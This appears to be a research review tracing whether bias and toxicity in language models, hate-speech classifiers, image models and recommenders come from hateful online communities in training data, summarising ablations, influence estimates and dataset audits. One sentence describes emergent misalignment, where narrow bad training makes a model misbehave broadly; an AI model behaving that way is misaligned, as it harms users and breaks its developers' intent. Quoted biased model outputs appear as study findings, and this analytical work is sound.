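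However, the small numbers are less impressive than they look, because many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can easily move a rare word's embedding. Removing 1,000 articles probably changed the position of those words more than it changed the newspaper's overall portrayal of women in science. The experiment does prove that a stereotype of this kind can come entirely from respectable journalism, but it can't show how much hateful posts would add in a corpus that contained both.

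### Web pages and Wikipedia

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared whole sources of text by training BERT on English pages from Common Crawl, on English Wikipedia, or on both. They trained four sizes of the model, from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They measured hostility by having the models complete short sentences about some 50 groups and using a classifier to rate how negative the most likely words were. They measured gender stereotyping by comparing how strongly the models associated 28 occupations with "he" and with "she".

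The models trained on web pages gave the most negative completions, such as "stupid" and "insane", and one produced "Muslim people are dangerous". The models trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative ones, such as "injured". Ali and colleagues call this a difference in toxicity, but they measured negative sentiment, a broader category that includes words like "injured" that aren't insults. Gender stereotyping followed a different pattern, rising slightly with model size in the Wikipedia models and seeming to fall in the web models.

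The training texts partly explain these results. Sentences about nearly every group were more negative in the web pages than in Wikipedia. Wikipedia used male pronouns with "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often, perhaps because most of its biographies are about men. But the web pages used female pronouns with "nurse" and "teacher" more often, so Wikipedia was not clearly the more stereotyped source.

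The researchers then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, whichever source they had learned from. Sentences containing words such as "gay" and "homosexual" still had unusually high error rates in every case. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning examples.

This is reasonable evidence that models learn more hostility from unmoderated text and can still learn stereotypes from moderated text. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hateful groups, because a web crawl differs from an encyclopedia in its subjects, style and authors as well as its moderation. The models were also small and trained only briefly.

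### The same model with and without Reddit

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the counterfactual. It tested 25 open models that had the same design and about a billion parameters each, and differed only in their training data. One was trained on the Dolma corpus and another on Dolma without its Reddit posts. Both were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the second model's data included more text from Dolma's other sources. On both benchmarks below, a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyping sentences, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

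| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.17 (53.79–58.53) | 60.97 (58.89–63.05) |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.29 (53.91–58.65) | 60.40 (58.32–62.48) |

The differences are negligible, and chance alone produces much larger ones. When the researchers tested ten smaller models trained on identical text from different random starting points, the CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84 to 52.77.

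The test is not ideal. Reddit is mostly ordinary conversation, Dolma had already gone through a toxicity filter, and both versions still contained hateful pages from other sites. The test also compared only one model of each kind. The result makes it unlikely that Reddit as a whole is a major source of these stereotypes, but comparing similar models that differed only in text from hateful communities would be much more informative.

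Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. They measured this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

A word-association measure is positive when two words, such as "Italy" and "lazy", appear together more often than chance predicts. The more this measure favoured the stereotyping word over its opposite in a corpus, the more the model tended to favour the stereotyping sentence. The correlation appeared within the first few thousand training steps and remained after post-training. It doesn't show who wrote the text, but recent audits found so few hateful documents that they are unlikely to supply most of the pairings between common words.

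Counts of occupations also suggest that the bias comes from ordinary text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma for 220 occupations, using up to 100,000 documents for each. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. OLMo 7B, the base model trained on Dolma, reproduced and slightly exaggerated the imbalance. This is only a correlation, but a few forums are unlikely to have caused an imbalance across most of the occupations.

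### Influence estimates for large models

For large language models, even one retraining run is expensive, so researchers have adapted the method that Brunet and colleagues used. The usual estimate of how much a training text *z* influenced an output *q* is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

*L* is the model's loss, or prediction error, on a text. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to predict *z* also makes the model more likely to write *q*, and the score is high. *H* is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and it corrects for some weight changes affecting the loss more than others. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also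 assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether these estimates find the right texts. They trained pairs of small models, one on the full data and the other on the same data without any sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For the test questions that only the full model got right, they looked at which training sentences received the highest scores. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, although a keyword search found the right sentences every time. The best figure for facts was 35%.

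Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy". Such indirect links are useful to linguists, but they make it harder to trace a model's prejudice to a particular website. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame".

In the researchers' experiment with facts, removing the sentences that linked the two names in each fact lowered the accuracy of the model trained on Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The search probably missed some relevant sentences, but a model can also guess an answer from related text. A stereotype could survive the removal of its most explicit statements in the same way.

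Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on toxic output in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit, and estimated which documents had most influenced the model's toxic continuations. They then removed the most influential documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

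An ordinary toxicity classifier did better than these estimates at choosing what to remove. When the researchers replaced the documents it flagged with clean text, the model's average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.339, a 39% drop. The comparison favors the classifier, because it also scored the model's output. Even so, the estimates clearly missed the main sources of the toxicity.

Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, and penalised the model for predicting the worst-scoring 2%. This brought the toxicity score down to 0.101, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that those tokens had caused 80% of the toxicity. A penalty teaches the model to avoid certain words, which does more than leaving them out of the training data would.

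Standard estimates of a training text's influence can favour texts with similar wording over texts with a similar meaning. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) try to avoid this in *Concept Influence* by measuring a text's influence on a concept inside the model instead of on one example sentence. They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The method could work well for studying prejudice, since a model can express the same hostility in many different words.

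Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Both a company accused of training on a hateful forum and its accuser would have a motive to do this. The best protection is to retrain the model without the suspected texts, as Brunet and colleagues did.

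### Exact-text search

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a much simpler approach. It searches the complete training data of an open OLMo model, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that match the model's answer word for word.

The system is fast because it has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so finding them takes around 40 comparisons instead of trillions. For each answer, the system finds the longest matching passages and keeps those with the least common words, which is about 23 passages for a 450-token answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

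A match proves that those exact words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document shown or would have answered differently without it. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the matches are not causal. A match would be a strong clue to the source of an antisemitic slogan that appears on only one forum, but useless for a phrase as common as "The nurse said that she". Changes in wording can also make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the search on computer code with renamed variables and found that it often failed to rank the true source first for longer passages.

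Nobody seems to have published a study that uses OLMoTrace on hateful or stereotyped output. Its developers' examples cover fact-checking, creative phrases and mathematics. The closest use is in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which traced a large OLMo model's moral judgements in several languages. For answers in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, 72–78% of the retrieved documents came from DCLM, a general web corpus. This doesn't show what kind of community wrote them.

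### Which biases plausibly come from hateful groups?

Slurs, conspiracy slogans and calls for violence are rare in most writing, so a small number of communities could supply a large share of the examples a model sees. Occupational stereotypes are too widespread for a small group of sites to supply most of them. The experiments fit this distinction fairly well. Adding 4chan posts to a fixed corpus made models more toxic, while training on newspapers alone was enough for models to associate science with men.

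However, the Dolma audit, the Lee Luda chatbot and the experiment with partisan tweets all showed that hostile text doesn't always come from hateful groups, so it is safer to attribute open hostility in a model to hostile text than to any particular kind of community.

Forum text may also contribute to gender stereotypes. In Yahia and colleagues' comparison, removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, even though the overall scores hardly changed. The comparison had only one model of each kind, so this could easily be chance. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

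Some biases don't match simple counts of words in the training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers without specifying their gender in the prompt. After post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model had chosen a woman half the time, the final model would do so about 76% of the time. Yet the examples used in the first stage of post-training contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly associated the 15 occupations tested with men. Something other than the number of gendered words must have caused most of the shift, and removing hateful posts would be unlikely to reverse it.

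The benchmarks make the distinction hard to test. Yahia and colleagues also scored Pythia 1B, another open model, before training. On CrowS-Pairs, the untrained model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence in 57.8% of the gender pairs and 21.5% of the sexual orientation pairs, probably because the sentences differed in length and wording. After training, the figures were 58.4% and 46.2%. Nearly all of the change during training was in sexual orientation, even though the final scores make gender look like the stronger bias.

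## Do classifiers inherit bias from hateful text?

Text classifiers can inherit bias from their pretraining text, but the human-labeled examples used to train them usually matter more. Either source can introduce bias without containing hateful text. Training on posts from hateful communities can even improve a hate-speech detector. In image models, racial stereotypes increased with the size of the web dataset in some cases and decreased in others, and the audits don't link these stereotypes to hateful captions.

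To build a text classifier, a developer typically takes a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, adds a final layer that outputs a category, and fine-tunes it on labelled posts. The model may learn to associate a group with hostile words during pretraining or from the labelled posts. Developers of newer systems often skip fine-tuning and ask a large language model whether a post is hateful.

### Partisan text in pretraining

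In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied only the pretraining text. They collected six sets of text of similar size, three from news sites (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). They continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each set.

To measure a model's politics, the researchers used the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores people on a social scale and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". They then compared the total probability it gave to words such as "agree" and "endorse" with the total for words such as "refute" and "oppose". Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97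 to −3.03, or from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60, and news text changed it by 0.64. Adding more partisan text and training for longer did not push the models to the extremes.

The researchers then fine-tuned the four left- and right-leaning versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled hate-speech data. Overall, they performed almost equally well. On one version of the data, their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful posts and accuracy on harmless ones) ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. The table gives their scores out of 100 for hate aimed at particular groups.

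| Further pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text did better on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text did slightly better on hate against white people. Feng and colleagues also say that right-leaning models tend to do better on hate against men. That is true of the right-leaning news version, but the right-leaning Reddit version scored worst of all four on hate against men.

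These effects are small, and the group scores come without margins of error. The best and worst versions differ by more than two points only for men. Scores often differ more between groups than between versions. Every version did two to three points worse on hate against women than on hate against Black people, so partisan text cannot be the main cause of that gap.

The experiment is also weak evidence about hateful text. To avoid building hateful models, the researchers ran a hate-speech classifier over the partisan text and removed what it flagged before training. The remaining text was mostly ordinary political argument, and training on it still slightly changed which groups' abuse a detector caught.

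They suggest combining models with different leanings, and their combined detector reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. But combining models usually helps even if they differ only in their random starting points, so a group of politically identical models would have been a better comparison.

### The labelled examples usually matter more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested how much of a classifier's bias comes from the pretrained model. Their main example was a toxicity classifier built by fine-tuning RoBERTa on almost 130,000 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They looked at 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

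Researchers had RoBERTa complete short sentences about each group and scored how negative its 20 most likely words were. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing each identity word. The two measures were correlated (0.59), as one would expect if the classifier had inherited RoBERTa's bias.

However, the words that RoBERTa described negatively also tended to appear in toxic comments in the labelled data. A regression estimated the contribution of each factor while holding the other fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in RoBERTa's negativity towards a group was associated with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic comments naming the group was associated with a 6.3% rise.

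Changing the pretrained model directly had little effect either. When the researchers added random noise to its embeddings or skipped pretraining, the median bias fell slightly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. They found the same in a second task, guessing people's occupations from online biographies. Even after they used an algorithm to remove gender associations from the embeddings before fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she".

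In one case, pretraining clearly influenced the classifier's biases. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that contained an identity word from the labelled data, so that fine-tuning could teach the classifier nothing about those words. The pretrained model's biases after fine-tuning hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones), and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern entirely after the same deletion. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa, the pretrained model, had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. They didn't trace this to particular pages, and schoolyard insults appear on many kinds of sites.

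The two studies are compatible. Feng and colleagues showed that pretraining text has an effect when the labelled data stays the same, but the effect was only a point or two for most groups. Steed and colleagues asked what accounts for most of the differences between groups, and an effect that small would not account for a large share. They also measured different errors. Feng and colleagues measured how well detectors handled hate against each group, while Steed and colleagues measured how often detectors flagged harmless comments.

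The deletion experiment suggests that labelled data largely determines how a classifier treats a word when there are many examples of it, but that the classifier relies on what the pretrained model learned when there are few or none. Pretraining is therefore probably more important for rare slurs, small minorities and new coded phrases, which labelled datasets seldom cover.

Some bias corrections do survive later fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model on one task with a penalty for bias, then discarding the final layer and fine-tuning the model without the penalty on a new task, such as hate-speech detection. Steed and colleagues report that this can reduce bias in the new task. They see this as consistent with their own results because the correction itself happens during fine-tuning.

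### How identity words become signals of hate

The Wikipedia comments come from Dixon and colleagues (2018), whose *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* explained why classifiers react to identity words. In their labelled data, the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. A comment with that word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment:

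$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})}{P(\text{toxic})}=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}=\frac{3\%}{0.5\%}=6$$

When the word "gay" appears disproportionately in toxic training comments, a classifier reduces its error by treating the word as evidence of toxicity. This inference is correct for those comments but fails on a platform where gay people mostly write about their own lives.

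If a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 harmless posts that name a group (12%) and 30 of 1,000 other harmless posts (3%), its false positive rates differ by 9 percentage points. The overall rate can hide this gap. If 50,000 of a million harmless posts name the group, the classifier wrongly flags 6,000 of those and 28,500 of the other 950,000. The total is 34,500 posts, or 3.45%, which is close to the 3% rate for posts that don't name the group. People who often mention the group are still affected more, because each harmless post that names it is four times as likely to be flagged. Steed and colleagues therefore report a ratio instead of a difference, dividing the rate for posts with an identity word by the overall rate. In this example, the ratio is 12 ÷ 3.45, or about 3.5.

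Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding to the training data Wikipedia passages that used the identity words. They assumed these passages were not toxic, and added enough of them that the words were no longer so strongly associated with toxicity. The classifier became less biased without getting worse overall. Adding harmless examples worked better in their experiment than deleting examples did in Steed and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because correcting an association that a pretrained model already has requires examples that contradict it.

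### How annotators penalise a dialect

Bias against African American English has a different cause, since it can arise from posts that name no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators of several widely used datasets were more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label those tweets offensive as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues found a similar racial bias that year in every dataset they examined.

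One likely reason is that annotators don't know who wrote a tweet or to whom. A phrase that is friendly between two speakers of the dialect can look rude to an outsider. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

This bias is harder to fix by adding data, because new tweets will reinforce the mistake if the same annotators label them in the same way. Deleting truly hateful posts wouldn't help, since the problem is harmless posts with the wrong label. The labels have to improve, which could mean giving annotators more context or hiring people who know the dialect.

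### Detectors trained on hateful communities

A hate-speech detector must recognize how hateful people write. Caselli, Basile and colleagues built *HateBERT* (2021) by continuing BERT's pretraining on about 1.5 million Reddit comments from 2012 to 2015, taken from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Only about 17% of the comments contain a word from the researchers' list of offensive terms, so a search for those terms would have missed most of them.

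The new model, HateBERT, is biased. Its top three completions for "Women are ___" were all insults about intelligence, while BERT's top completion was "excluded". Caselli and colleagues call HateBERT "intrinsically biased" and advise against using detectors based on it without human supervision.

Even so, it was the better starting point for a detector. The researchers fine-tuned both models on three labelled sets of tweets. The score is the F1 averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes.

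| Test data | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Abuse aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Hate speech against women and migrants | 0.480 | 0.516 |

The improvement on offensive language is about the size of the variation between runs, but the other two improvements are clearer. A model can produce insults and still detect them well, because both depend on knowing how people use insults. The labelled tweets then teach it to flag insults instead of writing them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that some exposure to 4chan made toxicity easier to suppress.

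HateBERT's advantage didn't always hold on other data. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on hate speech against women and migrants and tested them on the broader category of offensive language, HateBERT scored 0.543 and BERT 0.572. HateBERT's training comments also came disproportionately from one community, r/fatpeoplehate, which attacked people for their weight.

The researchers didn't train another BERT on the same number of ordinary Reddit comments, so part of HateBERT's gain may come from learning informal writing. They also didn't measure false positive rates for different groups. HateBERT flagged fewer harmless tweets overall in some tests, but it could still flag more of the harmless tweets that mention women.

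Yoder and colleagues (2023) dealt with false alarms directly in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*. They wanted to detect white-supremacist language, which often contains no slurs and which labelled datasets rarely cover. They labelled each post by its source instead of having people label it. Text from extremist forums and leaked chats counted as white supremacist, and neutral text from similar kinds of sites did not.

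With only those two kinds of text, a classifier could easily learn to treat any mention of Jews or Black people as a sign of white supremacy, since neutral conversations mention them much less. So the researchers added anti-racist text, which discusses the same groups and many of the same subjects from an opposing view. They found that this addition reduced the bias, and that their training approach helped the classifier work on text from new sources.

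Labeling text by its source produces some errors, because people on extremist forums also discuss football and car repairs. But the method puts to practical use hateful text that a general filter would remove, and its anti-racist examples serve much the same purpose as Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia passages.

### Hateful captions and image models

Image classifiers can also learn from text. CLIP, a widely used design, learns from captioned pictures to place pictures and text in a shared embedding space, with each picture close to captions that fit it. To classify a photo, the model compares it with a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a criminal", and chooses the closest. It can therefore apply labels that nobody trained it to use.

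Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the captions in two open datasets for training such models. LAION-400M has about 400 million image and caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion with English captions. The researchers took 100,000 random captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A detector called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions for which at least one score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5:

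$$\text{rate}=100\times\frac{\text{captions with any score above }0.5}{\text{captions sampled}}$$

The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, or about 1.2 million and 8 million captions across the full datasets. This is a 15% increase, although Birhane and colleagues give a cautious figure of about 12% to allow for sampling error. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it amounts to fewer than five extra captions per 10,000.

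They suggest that looser filtering may explain the rise. LAION's builders kept only pairs whose picture and caption were scored as similar enough by an existing CLIP model. They lowered the minimum score from 0.30 for the smaller dataset to 0.28 for the larger one. The larger dataset may also draw more heavily on low-quality parts of the web.

The detector does not count hate speech reliably. One caption with a hateful score of 0.90 was a political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Another high-scoring caption described sadomasochistic pornography. False alarms could account for most of what the detector flagged, as in the older audits of web text. The comparison between the datasets is more trustworthy than either dataset's figure if the detector makes similar mistakes on both.

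LAION also rates how likely each image is to be unsafe for work. After the researchers removed every pair above the recommended limit, the detector still rated 0.24% of the remaining captions as hateful. Some violent captions about women accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that checks only images would miss them.

### Labelling faces

The same group tested whether models trained on the larger dataset are more biased. The models labelled photographs of 597 people, who wore matching grey T-shirts and had chosen their own race and gender categories. The eight possible labels were human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The method multiplies the similarity between a photograph and each label by 100 before turning it into a probability, so a label whose similarity is only 0.02 higher than another's is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable.

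*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on the larger dataset labelled Black men as criminals roughly five times as often as models trained on the smaller one. A news summary, *More Scraped Data, Greater Bias*, gives the rates as 77.4% and 14%. The rate for Black women doubled.

A later audit of more models, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect depends on the model's size. It compared 14 trained models, including several designs trained on each dataset. In the larger models, the larger dataset increased the "criminal" rate by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it reduced the rate by 20% and 47%, respectively. These appear to be percentage points, because in one small model the rate fell from 99% to 80% for Black men and from 98% to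 51% for Latino men.

A falling rate does not necessarily mean less racial bias. In another small model, the rate fell from 89% to 49% for Black men and from 63% to 27% for white men, but the gap between them shrank only from 26 to 23 percentage points.

The two papers' findings also differ on how often the models chose "human being". In the 2023 paper, the larger dataset halved the rate, but in the 2024 paper, it raised the rate for every race and gender. The 2024 result is safer to use because it covers a wider range of models, but the difference shows how much the outcome depends on which models are tested.

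The test is also harsh, because seven of its eight labels are insulting and none is an ordinary alternative such as "man" or "student". A model may also confuse plain photographs of unsmiling people with police mugshots, which would help explain why one labelled 63% of white men as criminals. But this can't explain the difference between Black and white men, because the photographs are standardised.

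None of this shows that hateful captions caused the labels. The two datasets differ only slightly in their share of hateful captions, and they also differ in size and content. Ordinary news photographs with crime captions could teach the same association. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that the size of the dataset predicts how closely a model's snap judgements about faces resemble people's. So larger datasets may teach models more of the stereotypes common in society.

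### Asking a language model whether a post is hateful

Large language models can classify posts without fine-tuning, and identity words alone seem to affect the newest ones less. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences. They filled each of 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with the names of seven groups in turn. Nothing else changed, so any difference between groups had to come from the name.

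For each template, they calculated a group's excess error by taking the model's error for that group (1 if it was wrong, 0 if it was right) and subtracting its average error for the other six. If a model got only the version about women wrong, the excess for women was 1. If it also got three of the other six wrong, the excess was 0.5. They averaged these values separately over all hateful templates and all harmless ones.

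The differences between groups largely disappeared on the harmless templates. An apparent gap in the full test came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. This is an improvement on the older classifiers that flagged the word "gay" by itself, but HateCheck dates from 2021, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data.

Some of the models were worse at detecting hate against women. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two hateful sentences about women.

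Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their decisions. In 22 of the 30 templates where they could compare Hy4's explanations, the sentence about women was described as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, while the explanation for the same sentence about another group cited that group's protected status. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected trait did not close the gap. The cause is unknown because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the study didn't examine training data.

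### Countries and languages

Chatbots increasingly remember details about their users, such as where they live. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) tested whether these details affect hate-speech detection. They told five open models to adopt the identity of someone from a particular country and asked whether posts were hateful. In other tests, they translated the posts into that country's language, with or without the identity instruction. The table gives the percentage of hateful posts that each model missed.

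| Model | Neither | Country identity | Translated post | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 56.3 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 42.4 | 31.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4 mini | 7.7 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Country identities had a much larger effect than translation. Llama missed 79% of hateful posts when given a Russian or Bruneian identity, but it also missed 60% with an American identity and 54% with a British one, so much of the increase seems to come from being given any identity at all. The British figure is based on only 50 hateful posts. Phi 4 mini missed few hateful posts but scored poorly overall, which suggests it flagged too many harmless ones.

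Doubtful labels make the rates look worse than they are. Piot and colleagues read a sample of missed posts and doubted the original label in 74% of cases. One post labeled hateful said "I hate racist people very much." A model that classifies this post as not hateful is right, but its answer is counted as a miss in the table.

Fine-tuning helped Llama considerably. The researchers penalised it when it answered correctly without a country identity but incorrectly with one. The rate for an Afghan identity fell from 67% to 33%. It also fell for several countries not used in the fine-tuning, but was still 68% for Russia.

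The experiment varied the prompt, not the training data, so it can't show whether hateful text caused any of these errors. Its posts were also translated from English, so they would rarely contain the slurs and coded phrases that native speakers use. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) tests labelled data more directly by training a classifier on each of 14 languages and testing it on all the others. Annotators judge hate by local standards, so a classifier trained on one country's labels could apply those standards, as well as the vocabulary it learned, to posts in another language.

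## Do recommenders learn from hateful groups?

Platform recommenders learn mainly from what users join, watch and like, so a hateful group can influence a recommender that never processes the group's posts. Scraped web text enters these systems mainly through the language models that some platforms now build into them. Facebook's researchers found in 2016 that its recommendation tools accounted for most joins to extremist groups. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a recommender with and without hateful groups and compares the results.

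### What recommenders learn from

X ranks posts in its main feed with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to X (2026), the model takes a user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on, and predicts how likely that user is to do each of 15 things with a new post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

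Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. Because the recommender predicts how each user will react, a racist post that most people would report can still score high for someone who usually likes such posts.

X adapted the code for its ranking model from Grok-1, an open language model, and calls the result "Grok-based". X doesn't say that the ranking model also kept anything Grok-1 had learned from text. Separate classifiers do process the content of posts, for example to detect spam.

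YouTube has gone further. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe a recommender, already in use on YouTube, that starts from Google's language model Gemini. They build it in three stages:

1. They give every video a short code, called a semantic ID, based on its content. Similar videos get similar codes, and so do videos that the same people often watch.
2. They train Gemini further on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples are watch histories, and half are information about videos, such as titles, descriptions and automatic captions.
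3. They train the model on clicks, so that it produces the code of a video the user is likely to watch next.

Hateful material could influence this system through Gemini's original training text, the titles and captions of hateful videos, or the habits of the people who watch them. To see how much the language model contributed, He and colleagues trained four versions of the system. The table shows recall, the share of tests in which the model's top ten suggestions led to the video the user watched.

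| Starting point | Without stage 2 | With stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Once the model had trained on YouTube's data, starting from Gemini added only 0.01 to its accuracy, so most of the accuracy comes from YouTube's own data. The small gain doesn't limit how much bias Gemini could bring, because a tiny change in average accuracy can hide a large change for a small group of users or videos. He et al. didn't measure bias.

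The new system also recommends a wider range of videos. On Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, 95% of its recommendations were spread across 13 times as many videos as the older system's. This helps little-known channels, which could include hateful ones that moderators have missed.

Semantic IDs are now common in large recommenders. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists Google, Meta and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou among the companies that use them for ranking, partly because they help with items too new to have any behavioural data. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining mixes recommendation data with general text, mathematics and code, which gives web text another way in. (Facebook's AI Mode is a different case, since it writes answers from posts that it retrieves.)

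### How shared membership links groups

A simple way to recommend groups is to compare their member lists. Spertus, Sahami and Buyukkokten (2005), in *Evaluating similarity measures*, compared six methods of recommending communities on Orkut, an early Google social network. Cosine similarity, which the embedding tests also use, works for member lists too. It divides the number of shared members by the square root of the two group sizes multiplied together:

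$$\cos(A,H)=\frac{|A\cap H|}{\sqrt{|A|\times|H|}}$$

Suppose that group A discusses local news and has 10,000 members. A hateful group, H, has 400 members, of whom 200 also belong to A. Their similarity is

$$\frac{200}{\sqrt{10{,}000\times 400}}=\frac{200}{2{,}000}=0.10$$

Group B, a hiking group, has 10,000 members and shares 500 with A, so its similarity to A is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05. A recommender that ranks by this measure doesn't use any text from the groups. It will suggest the hateful group above the hiking group to A's members, although only 2% of them belong to the hateful group and 5% belong to the hiking group.

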